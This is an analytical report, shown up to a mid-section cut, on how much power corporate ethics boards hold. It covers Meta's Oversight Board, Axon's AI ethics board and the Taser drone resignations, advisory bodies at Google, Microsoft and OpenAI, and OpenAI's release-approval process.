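A ruling on a case is binding unless carrying it out could break the law. Meta's lawyers check for this before the company restores a post. The board also can't review a case if the post is unlawful in a country connected to it and a ruling to allow it could lead to criminal liability or government action against Meta. Meta decides which cases this rule excludes, but it must give the board its reasons.

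The binding part of a decision settles only what happens to the post or account in the case. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it doesn't have to act on them unless it determines that it has the technical and operational capacity.

The board's recommendations about Meta's policies don't bind the company, and neither do the policy advisory opinions it writes when Meta asks for guidance on a broader question. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days, a form of "comply or explain", but it can reply that it is still considering whether a change is feasible.

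Meta also controls much of the evidence. It has to provide the post, its history and the reasons for the original decision. If the board asks for more, Meta may decline on several grounds, including its own judgment that the board doesn't reasonably need the information.

The bylaws protect the board's existing powers fairly well. Meta needs the trustees' consent to amend the part that sets out its own obligations, and it also needs the consent of two-thirds of the board's members if the amendment would take away an authority the board already has. But the bylaws set no minimum number of cases that Meta must refer, so Meta could make the board less important without amending them.

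### Counting decisions and recommendations

The board had decided 74 cases by December 2023, according to *Burden of Proof*, a 2024 paper by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues on how the board tracks Meta's response to its advice. Meta counted another 53 decisions in 2024, bringing the total to at least 127.

Nineteen of those 53 were summary decisions, in which Meta had already admitted its mistake and reversed itself. At least 36% of the year's decisions therefore went against Meta's original choice, but in those 19 cases the board didn't make Meta do anything it still opposed. Including them in the rate at which the board "overturns" Meta exaggerates the board's power. That rate also doesn't measure how often Meta's moderators are wrong, because the board picks difficult and important cases.

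Meta appears to have obeyed the board's rulings. Clegg (2021) wrote in *Facebook’s Response to the Oversight Board’s First Set of Recommendations* that the company had carried out the first rulings immediately. According to Particle.news' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years*, the board's review of its first five years found that Meta had upheld the board's rulings.

The record on recommendations is harder to interpret because the published percentages count more than completed implementation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 and had committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of them. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a total of 317, with 74% implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already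 does. Shopifreaks made a much stronger claim by shortening a similar figure to say that Meta had implemented about 75%.

Shiffman and colleagues give a more useful breakdown of the 242 recommendations the board had made by December 2023. A recommendation is "closed" when Meta has stopped giving updates on it, because it has either finished the work or refused to do it.

| Status, as judged by the board | Share of all recommendations | Share of closed recommendations |
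|---|---|---|
| Implemented, with published evidence | 17% | 26% |
| Partly implemented, with published evidence | 10% | 15% |
| In progress | 33% | – |
| Meta reports it as done or as existing work, without published evidence | 19% | 29% |
| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 5% | 7% |
| Declined, ignored or substantially changed by Meta | 15% | 23% |
| Awaiting a first response | 1% | – |

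Adding the first four rows, as the annual report does, gives 79%. Counting only recommendations with published evidence of at least partial implementation gives 27%. The difference comes entirely from what one counts as success. Among closed recommendations, 41% have such evidence and another 30% were declined in some form. These figures are three years old, and some of the work then in progress has presumably been finished.

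### Who decides that advice has been followed

Meta sorts its responses to the board's recommendations into five groups on its *Oversight Board recommendations* page: implementing in full, implementing in part, assessing feasibility, work Meta already does, and no further action. A committee of board members, formed in July 2021, makes a separate assessment using the categories in the table, based on public information and Meta's internal data.

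The board set up this system after finding that it couldn't tell what Meta had done. In one early case, it asked for a report on how Meta had enforced its rules in general during the Covid-19 pandemic. Meta instead promised to communicate about its work against Covid-19 misinformation. The board now discusses its recommendations with Meta after publishing them and usually adds a test for whether the company has carried them out.

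Meta doesn't always use that test. In 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers and journalists follow what was spreading on its platforms, and offered a replacement. The board recommended that the replacement be at least as good. Its test was whether at least 75% of a representative sample of users said in a survey that they could reasonably continue or conduct research with the new tool. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked the recommendation complete. It cited improvements to the tool and conversations with users, but no survey result.

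In a related recommendation, the board asked Meta to admit CrowdTangle's former users to the new tool within three weeks of applying. The board wanted a list of those users and how long each had waited. Meta refused to share the list for privacy reasons and marked this recommendation complete too. The changes may have helped researchers, but an outsider can't tell from Meta's label whether the board got what it asked for.

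### Donald Trump's suspension

The Trump case was the largest test of the board's binding power. On 6 January 2021, as his supporters attacked the US Capitol, Trump published two posts expressing sympathy for them. Facebook, as the company was then called, removed the posts and blocked him for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely. Two weeks later it asked the board to review its actions.

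The board asked Facebook 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether the platform's design had helped spread Trump's posts.

On 5 May 2021 the board ruled that Facebook had been right to suspend Donald Trump in January but wrong to make the suspension indefinite, because its rules contained no such penalty. Fortune (2021) reported that Facebook normally had seven days to carry out a ruling, but the board gave it six months to review the case and choose a penalty consistent with its rules.

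In June, Facebook set the suspension at two years from January 2021 and published new penalties for public figures who break its rules during civil unrest. It restored Trump's accounts in early 2023.

The ruling bound Facebook to decide again, but a permanent ban, a fixed suspension or an early return could all have complied. In the terms used for release decisions, the board vetoed one option and sent the matter back to management. That may have been right, since a board that invents a penalty has the same problem as a company that does. But Facebook still made the most important decision in the case.

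The ruling came with policy recommendations, which took much longer. In one, the Board asked Facebook to publish figures by region and country on the accounts it restricts. Meta closed this recommendation as partly implemented in the second half of 2025, more than four years later. The reports it cited cover the European Union.

### Hun Sen's video

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, streamed a speech live on his Facebook page. He told opponents who accused his party of buying votes that they could choose between the courts and a beating. Meta's reviewers concluded that the video broke its rule against inciting violence, but the company left it up because it considered the speech newsworthy. Users appealed to the board, and Meta also referred the case to it.

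On 29 June 2023 the board ruled that Meta must remove the video. It also recommended that Meta immediately suspend Hun Sen's Facebook page and Instagram account for at least six months. Cambodia's government responded by barring the board's members from the country.

Meta took the video down. Two months later it declined to suspend the accounts, saying that suspension would be inconsistent with its policies, including the rules for public figures it wrote after the Trump case.

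This case is the closest the board's record comes to a controlled comparison. The same members considered the same speech and issued a binding ruling and an advisory recommendation on the same day, and Meta followed only the ruling. Meta had wanted to keep the video up, so the binding ruling probably changed the outcome.

The two requests didn't carry equal risk for Meta, though. Removing a video more than five months after the speech carried little, but suspending the head of a government a few weeks before a national election could have led Cambodia to block Facebook. Meta might have refused the suspension even under a binding ruling, and it might have removed the video on advice alone. Across the board's whole record, too, rulings mostly concern one post, while recommendations may require months of engineering, so Meta's better record on rulings doesn't isolate the effect of binding force.

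### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. It replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to one another's posts. The board had no power to stop these changes, which affected far more people than any ruling on a single post.

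The bylaws also don't require Meta to consult the board before it changes a rule, though the company can ask for a policy advisory opinion. The board published no such opinion before these changes, and it is unclear whether Meta sought members' views in private.

In April 2025, the board decided a group of cases about hateful speech and criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Star, describes two of the board's requests: that Meta assess whether the changes could have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis, and that it publish an assessment of Community Notes every six months.

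Meta said in June 2025 that it was assessing the feasibility of studying how the new rules might harm gay and transgender people and populations outside the West. It gave the same answer to a request to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy, an edit that would take a few minutes. Almost a year later, its table still listed all of these as "assessing feasibility". Meta's 80% figure counts answers like these together with real commitments.

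The board had more opportunity to influence the next stage because Meta asked for its advice before acting, although Meta still made the decision. In November 2025 the board accepted Meta's request for an opinion on expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. It advised Meta to keep the system out of places where it could create new risks until the company showed that it had reduced those risks. In June 2026 Meta said it would partly implement this advice. By September it was planning to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, and the board again warned of risks, as FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026) reported.

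### Money, accounts and AI since 2025

Meta's support for the board has become less certain. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, based on unnamed sources, reported in 2026 that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board.

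In May 2026 the board announced new funding from Meta. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Carozza wrote that Meta had secured the board's operations through 2028 and would keep referring difficult cases. Shopifreaks gives the amount as $13 million, less than half of one year's funding under the 2024 pledge. The announcement is consistent with Platformer's report, because neither includes any commitment beyond 2028. A board that needs its next grant from the company it judges may become more careful about antagonising it, though the board's public criticism since then gives little sign of this.

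The Oversight Board's remit has grown to include decisions about accounts, which matter more to most users than decisions about a single post. Meta asked the board to review how the company disables accounts, and in June 2026 the board found that a ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

The board has also ruled on posts made with AI. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), it ordered Meta to remove a fake video of a local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. In another 2026 case, listed in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, it required Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman.

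The Board's advice on AI has had a more mixed reception. On 8 May 2026 Meta answered seven recommendations about AI-generated content and misinformation during crises, and promised to implement none of them in full. It agreed to implement three in part, including one on attaching invisible watermarks to the output of its own AI tools. It was assessing the feasibility of two, said it already followed another, and rejected a proposal for a separate set of public rules on AI-generated content.

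None of this gives the board a say over Meta's AI models. The bylaws cover what users post, except in private messages, and don't mention the release of new models. The board has published a report on whether language models stifle political speech, and Carozza wrote that the board would share its experience with AI developers, but this is only advice, and those companies have made no commitments to the board.

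### Small cases and large policies

Critics of the board argue that its rulings bind Meta only on small questions, while Meta keeps control of the large ones. The numbers support this criticism well. Meta reports that people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, and that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of them. If the total were 200 billion, an error rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 200 million wrongful removals per quarter, whereas the board issued 53 decisions in all of 2024.

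The board has complained about policies it can't compel Meta to change. After Brazil's 2022 election, it asked Meta to develop a way to measure how well it protects elections, and to publish the results. In an October 2026 statement, the Oversight Board (2026) wrote that Meta still had no such public measures. The statement followed two incidents, neither of which involved Meta ignoring a binding ruling. Meta had mistakenly acted against an Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement in the United States, and technical restrictions had affected the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election.

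Defenders reply that the board has done the most good through its advisory recommendations, because a changed rule applies to everyone, while a ruling helps one user. In its annual report, the board credits its advice with getting Meta to label content made or altered with AI. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the board's guidance led the company to give users more specific notices when it removes their posts after a government complaint. Meta also publicly explained how it compiles its lists of banned slurs, after a case about Arabic words that gay people had reclaimed.

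Both sides can be right. Meta seems to comply almost perfectly with the binding rulings, which have little reach, and less consistently with the recommendations, which have wide reach. The defenders' examples have a selection problem, since Meta might have labelled AI content anyway as its competitors and regulators moved the same way. The examples are more convincing for obscure changes that few others were asking for, such as the slur lists.

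The board's binding and advisory powers may also support each other. A binding case obliges Meta to explain its decision to the board, and the board can use the published ruling to criticise the policy behind that decision. A purely advisory board might get less attention when it criticised a policy. This would be hard to test without a similar company whose board could only advise.

### From posts to model releases

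An AI company could copy several of the Oversight Board's arrangements by putting the money for its ethics board in an irrevocable trust, protecting members from dismissal over their decisions, requiring every member of a panel to vote and setting deadlines for management's replies. Its ethics board could also state in advance, as the Oversight Board does, what would count as following a recommendation. Advice to "test the model more thoroughly" leaves management to decide when it has done enough, so the ethics board could instead name the test and the passing score, which would let others check whether management had complied.

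A board that rules on AI model releases would need to decide before launch, with the model held back by default. Meta's Oversight Board almost always acts after Meta has made its decision, and Hun Sen's video stayed online for more than five months before the board ordered its removal. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but the harm done in the meantime remains, and it can't recall a model once anyone can download its files. The Oversight Board's process can also take six months. A release board would need to work faster, perhaps on something like the Oversight Board's 30-day timetable for urgent cases.

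A board that reviews AI model releases would also need better access to evidence. Oversight Board members can watch a disputed video themselves, but nobody can judge a model's ability to help with a cyberattack by looking at it. Meta's right to refuse information is a nuisance in a dispute about a post, while a similar right for an AI company could make a release review pointless.

The largest difference between the Oversight Board and an AI ethics board is how much money compliance could cost the company. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, so its compliance shows that a company will keep a promise under public scrutiny when doing so costs little. Delaying an important model for three months could cost a company far more, and the Oversight Board's rulings offer little evidence of what management would do in that case.

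A release board could also have binding authority over the wrong decisions. Suppose it could block any model that exceeded the company's risk limits, but management only had to hear its advice before raising those limits. The board might win every dispute about a particular model but, like the Oversight Board in January 2025, have no vote on the most important change.

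## Advisory boards at Axon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove a post, but most corporate ethics boards can only advise, so their influence depends on whether management listens and what it risks by refusing. One of the best-documented examples is the advisory board at Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun. In June 2022 Axon announced a project that went further than one its board had just rejected. Within four days, the company had paused the project and nine board members had resigned.

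### Axon's board and its rules

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018 to advise it on AI products for the police. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board's purpose was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Members came from computer science, law, civil liberties and policing. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings.

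Axon's operating principles committed it to letting the board discuss any new AI or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, and to consulting the board before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. Axon also promised to explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how people might misuse them, but it didn't promise to follow the board's advice. Employees with concerns could go to a board member who acted as ombudsperson, or to a manager outside the AI team's chain of command.

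Members signed confidentiality agreements that let them discuss a technology in public once Axon had revealed it. If Axon dropped the idea, they had to keep it secret. These agreements were one reason some civil rights advocates were reluctant to join.

The board took time to become useful. Company presentations filled much of the early meetings, and members once learned about a product shortly before they had to discuss it. Axon responded by sending material in advance. It also asked the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to staff the board. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it. Members found they could help most before Axon began designing a product, when changes were easier to make.

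### Advice that Axon took

The board's best-known success was on face recognition. In June 2019 it concluded that the technology wasn't reliable enough to justify its use on police body cameras, partly because it made more mistakes with women and people of colour. The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching, which identifies a person by comparing their face with those in a database. Axon agreed not to proceed "given the current state of the technology", according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*.

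Axon gave up little at the time by making this promise. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, so it might not have launched one soon anyway. But it did give up a feature that some customers wanted, and doing so publicly made a quick reversal harder.

Other advice affected products Axon had already built. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with getting Axon to withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media. Axon also disconnected a feature from Axon Citizen, which lets the public send evidence to the police. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reports that members had worried about the anonymity of people reporting police misconduct.

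These accounts come from the board, whose members may overestimate their influence. But the members who resigned attacked Axon in their statement, so they had little reason to flatter the company. They also wrote that Axon had rejected some of their earlier advice.

### The vote on armed drones

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a planned Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. An ordinary Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A Taser on a drone might let them keep their distance without shooting anyone.

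The board spent more than a year on the idea and confined its review to the use it found most persuasive, a police trial in situations where approaching an armed person would endanger an officer. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) report in *Axon’s Project ION* that members first designed the safest trial they could, then voted on whether even that trial should go ahead. Under their safeguards, a supervisor would have to confirm that each use complied with policy before the Taser could fire. Police would need approval from local lawmakers, a human would make every decision to use force, and Axon could disable the drones of a customer that misused them.

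In May 2022 the board's members voted eight to four against the trial. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, but the majority doubted that police would follow them. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. Florida agencies alone employ about 1,100 previously dismissed officers in an average year.

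The board also had mixed evidence about Tasers in general, from a literature review that Axon had paid for. One study in Chicago found that police used force 10% more often after getting Tasers, with no matching fall in their use of guns, although incidents decreased after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often on shifts when some of them carried Tasers, but more aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first. In a Las Vegas study, officers used Tasers in place of intermediate and more severe force, but only in a training exercise that put them in no danger.

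Designing the trial before voting made sense for a board that could only advise. Axon couldn't answer a vote against the trial by offering a few more safeguards, because members had already assumed all of them. The design also prepared for an override. In their resignation statement, members wrote that they had been firm about the controls a trial would need because they knew Axon might go ahead anyway.

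### The school plan

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded by proposing a different use for the armed drone. Schools would keep drones in their ceilings, and a remote operator would use a network of cameras to fly one at an attacker. Axon planned a working prototype for 2023 and a full product for 2024, according to Government Fleet, a trade magazine.

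| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| May, less than three weeks before the announcement | The board votes 8 to 4 against the police trial |
| Tuesday 31 May | An Axon employee emails Friedman about the school plan, giving the board about two days to respond |
| Thursday 2 June | Axon announces the plan, and its shares rise by nearly 6% |
| Friday 3 June | Smith defends the plan in a public question session on Reddit |
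| Sunday 5 June | A board member tells Reuters that nine members are resigning, and Smith then announces a pause |
| Monday 6 June | The nine members publish their resignation statement |

Axon consulted its board at length about armed drones for the police, but it never asked members to evaluate drones in schools, which they had discussed only briefly. Management had already decided on the school plan when it gave the board two days' notice. This hardly counts as consultation, especially as the plan relied on constant surveillance, which the board had opposed for years. Press accounts disagree about whether Axon consulted the board, but claims that members never considered armed drones are wrong.

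The sources also differ on the size of the board, which had 11 members in June 2019 and later grew. The Policing Project's press release *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives 13, but it also reports a vote of 8 to 4, which adds up to 12. The former members' later report also gives 12, so the best figure is nine resignations out of 12. The Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* counts eight resignations, but nine people signed the statement.

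### What stopped the project

The vote, the resignations and the public reaction could each have led Axon to pause the project. The vote alone wasn't enough, because Axon knew the result and announced the project anyway. It may have mattered later, because it let reporters write that Axon had ignored its own experts.

Public criticism had some effect on the first day. Axon's press release mentioned the board's opposition about 1,200 words in, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Hours later, after many negative responses, Axon tweeted the board's full statement condemning the decision. But the criticism didn't stop the project immediately, and Smith was still promoting it on Friday.

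The resignations were the event closest in time to the pause. Dastin and Dave (2022), in *Axon halts Taser drone work*, reported that board member Wael Abd-Almageed had told Reuters about them before Smith's announcement on Sunday. Smith's statement that day mentioned members who had "chosen to withdraw", so he knew they were leaving. The Associated Press, in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, dated both the pause and the resignations to Monday, which obscures their order.

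This order of events is consistent with the resignations having tipped the decision, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of the public criticism, which had already lasted three days. Friedman and colleagues write that Axon paused "in light of these resignations", while Smith attributed the pause to feedback and public discussion. Both accounts come from people involved, and each suits the side that gave it. Without the resignations, Axon might have waited for the criticism to fade or paused a few days later.

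By the earlier override calculation, Axon also had little to gain from pressing on that week instead of pausing, because it had no armed drone to sell and didn't expect one until 2024. The members who resigned over aducanumab had a harder task because the FDA had already approved the drug.

### Would a veto have worked better?

During the Reddit session, Smith defended the board's lack of power. He wrote that its purpose was "to bring in police-skeptical view points". He argued that if the board had governing rights over the company, Axon would need to balance the skeptics with more people sympathetic to the police, which would defeat that purpose.

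This argument is convenient for a chief executive, but it raises a real difficulty in comparing binding and advisory boards, because a company may choose different members for a board that can stop its products. Smith said that the board's former police chiefs had supported the drone proposal. If Axon had replaced three of the eight opponents with people who agreed with the chiefs, the board would have approved the trial by 7 to 5, and having a veto would have made no difference.

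Even with the same members, a veto over the police trial might not have covered the school plan, which was a different use of the weapon. A veto over product launches might not have applied either, because the announcement was not a launch. To stop Axon on 2 June, the board would have needed power over the start of development or over public announcements, and the project would have had to be on hold by default until members reviewed it.

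Axon's promise to consult the board should have produced some delay, and the board believed that the announcement broke this promise. Smith replied that the drone was still an idea and that the board would have a say later. But the operating principles covered technologies that Axon was only considering, so the board had the better argument. This didn't help the board, because nobody could enforce the principles. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, Friedman said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

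Resigning gave the members leverage, but they could use it only once. The board disbanded soon afterwards, and Axon decided what would replace it.

### Axon since the resignations

In September 2022 Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. The Markup reported a year later that an Axon executive vice-president led the council and that the old board's reports no longer appeared to be on the company's website. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* says the council gives its views on a limited number of early-stage products each year. Early review was one of the old board's main recommendations, but the council can't comment on products it isn't shown. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) still lists it as an advisory body that gives the directors "insight" into responsible development.

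The pause on armed drones didn't last. In April 2023 Axon said it saw opportunities to equip robots with "less-lethal" devices, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Some shareholders objected, and the Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes alternatives to violence, proposed ending the armed drone work. Axon opposed the proposal, claiming that drones and better handheld Tasers together might avert up to 72% of fatal police shootings, but it didn't share the analysis behind this figure when The Markup asked. In September 2023 the company said it was still exploring the idea and had no such product for sale.

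Axon's other drone work has grown considerably. DRONELIFE (2025) describes Sky-Hero equipment that lets police look inside a building before they enter. Critical Communications Review (2026) reported that Dedrone, which detects and counters drones, passed $100 million in quarterly revenue in 2026.

Axon has also returned to face recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared people's faces with two watch lists of 6,341 and 724 people. About 50 officers took part. They didn't learn of any matches while on patrol, because trained staff reviewed the results later. Axon didn't make the recognition software, and Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* later identified Corsight as the supplier.

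In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) argued that facial recognition had become much more accurate since 2019 and that the trial was research rather than a launch. He wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from its new council, which leaves unclear whether the council supported the trial.

Axon's 2019 promise depended on the state of the technology, so resuming work after the technology improved doesn't necessarily break the promise. But the old board had set conditions for reconsidering face recognition, including equal accuracy across races and genders and an open democratic process before any police force adopted it. Axon told the Associated Press that poor lighting, distance and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman said Axon should publish its test results and that local legislators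 should have debated the trial first.

Axon did not need anyone outside the company to agree that the conditions had been met. Under a binding rule, the board or its successor would have had to vote to lift the restriction. Even after accepting advice, a company can later decide for itself that the advice no longer applies. By 2025, the people who gave Axon the advice were also no longer on the board.

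A legal requirement didn't delay the Edmonton trial either. Police submitted a privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, on the day they announced the test. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, the police believed they didn't need her approval for a trial. McLeod replied that the law had no exception for pilots. The cameras were running while her office reviewed the assessment.

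### Google's nine-day council

Google's outside council closed before it could give any advice. On 26 March 2019 the company announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight people who would meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Their views would inform Google's work, but Google didn't commit to following them.

Critics objected to some members, above all Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They accused her of prejudice against LGBT people and immigrants, according to the business school IMD. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition calling for her removal, and another member withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April.

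The case offers little evidence about binding power, because the council made no recommendations that Google could follow or reject. A veto wouldn't have resolved the objection to the council's members, and might have made the dispute worse by giving them real control over products. The closure is better evidence of employees' influence, since they had no formal say over the council but helped end it in nine days.

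### Microsoft's internal review

Microsoft's ethics review is internal, and it can affect individual sales. The company set up its Aether Committee in 2017 to advise senior leaders on AI. Since 2019 an Office of Responsible AI has run a separate review of what Microsoft calls "sensitive uses". Staff must report a planned system if it could affect someone's legal position or access to things such as jobs and credit, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office reviews each case with advice from Aether's experts and can set conditions. Senior executives decide the hardest cases, so the power to refuse a sale stays with management.

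Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead Aether, said in 2018 that the committee's work had led the company to cut off "significant sales". Other customers had to accept limits, such as a ban on using a product for face recognition. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had turned down a Californian police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped, and had refused to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of an unnamed country. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew tools meant to infer people's emotions from their faces and began requiring customers to apply for access to other face recognition features.

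These decisions are stronger evidence than Axon's promise about face matching, because Microsoft had customers ready to pay. They still don't show how much the reviewers contributed, since executives might have refused the same sales without them, particularly when face recognition was attracting bad publicity. Outsiders also can't judge how much money Microsoft gave up, because it didn't name the customers.

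Microsoft's published figures measure the reviewers' workload better than their influence. Its 2024 transparency report counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. To measure influence, outsiders would need to know how many of the submitted projects Microsoft refused, changed or approved unchanged.

### OpenAI's well-being council

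In October 2025 OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of eight researchers and clinicians. It advises the company on how products such as ChatGPT affect mental health, especially among young users. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its decisions, so the council cannot block a feature or require a change.

On the day OpenAI announced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI postponed the feature. The Wall Street Journal later reported that council members had unanimously objected to it at a meeting in January 2026. They reportedly feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks. In March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

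OpenAI therefore ended up doing what its advisers reportedly wanted, but the order of events is weak evidence that they caused it. The company didn't drop the plan when they objected. Over the next two months, it also faced doubts from staff and investors, and it was cutting back on side projects to concentrate on its main products. As at Axon, the experts' advice was one of several pressures against the plan, but this time the plan stopped without the council resigning.

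### Merck's duty to explain

The German drug company Merck (not the American company of the same name) has an outside panel that advises it on the ethics of using data and AI. According to IMD, the company's rules require management to explain in writing any decision to reject the panel's advice. This is a "comply or explain" rule, like Meta's duty to reply to the Oversight Board's recommendations.

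Requiring a written explanation makes it harder for managers to ignore advice or claim they misunderstood it. They have to settle on a reason, and the panel can later check whether that reason was sound. The rule puts more pressure on managers if directors or the public also read the explanation.

Smith gave plenty of reasons for the armed drone, but he gave them in public after deciding to proceed and before the board had explained its vote to Axon. A rule like Merck's might have slowed him down, but only if it had required him to answer the board's reasoning in writing before any announcement.

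IMD also claims that no business can give a veto to an advisory board made up largely of outsiders. Strictly, a board with a veto is no longer just advisory, but as a claim about outsiders this is too strong, because Meta has given outsiders binding power over individual posts. Companies may be unwilling to give outsiders similar power over products, but that doesn't mean they are unable to.

### When advice changes a decision

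In these cases, companies followed advice most readily when it came early or required them to give up little. Axon had no team building face matching in 2019 and no armed drone to sell in 2022. Microsoft's refusal of some sales shows that a company will sometimes give up more, but a few contracts matter less to a company its size than the launch of an important product would. Companies are less likely to follow advice that arrives just before a launch.

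Advisers also need some way to put pressure on a company that rejects their advice. Axon's advisers had their reputations and the right to speak publicly, but they could use that right only after the company revealed a technology. Until 2 June, confidentiality agreements prevented members from disclosing the drone proposal on their own. Axon had agreed to a public report on the board's decision, but members had only begun to prepare it. If the company had kept developing the drone quietly, there would have been no public reaction and much less pressure to stop. An advisory board would have more influence if it could publish its objection after a fixed period, even if management had announced nothing.

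The public record probably makes advisory boards look less effective than they are, because the press reports when nine members resign at once but not when a company quietly drops a product on its board's advice. Axon's confidentiality agreements made this bias worse by requiring members to keep such products secret.

But some failures also go little noticed. Axon's members said that the company had rejected their advice before 2022, but those disputes attracted far less attention because nobody resigned. Companies also like to publicise their own restraint. Smith began his 2025 post about resuming face recognition by recalling that Axon had once rejected it, and Microsoft's known refusals are the ones its leaders chose to mention. A record of all the advice given and management's answers, kept from the start and released once the commercial secrets were out of date, would show both the little-noticed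 successes and the little-noticed failures. Merck's rule already produces part of such a record, because each rejection leaves a written statement.

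## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to stop a release

OpenAI has both an advisory safety body and one with binding authority. A group of company leaders advises management on whether a model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, can stop a release even if management wants to go ahead. Few AI companies have given anyone that power, and the SSC's chair has described under oath how the committee has used it.

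### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds for dangerous fields such as cybersecurity and biology. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

A decision about a model can pass through three stages.

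1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards.
2. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the final decision on whether a model is safe enough belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated substitute.
3. The SSC oversees these decisions and may intervene. In OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published in February 2025, the company wrote that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved.

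The Safety Advisory Group is an internal advisory board much like Microsoft's Aether Committee, and its role has a weak legal basis. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes the group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold or has sufficient safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain, the campaign group that follows the restructuring, points out that this document doesn't give the group that responsibility. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the framework it publishes under that law, so OpenAI could probably bypass its advisers without breaching the law.

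The 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra strained this process. In August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It released the model, its first at the Critical level, on 3 September.

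OpenAI had promised to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model became Critical, because the existing version didn't specify safeguards for that level. Shortly before the launch, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical without making the update and was improvising its protections. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework. The economic models of advice support setting rules before anyone knows which AI system they will affect, but OpenAI was working out the safeguards with a particular launch in mind.

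OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the tests and the new protections, including stricter isolation and monitoring of the model's written reasoning. It doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC, so it doesn't show whether either body asked for these measures.

### What the agreement with California adds

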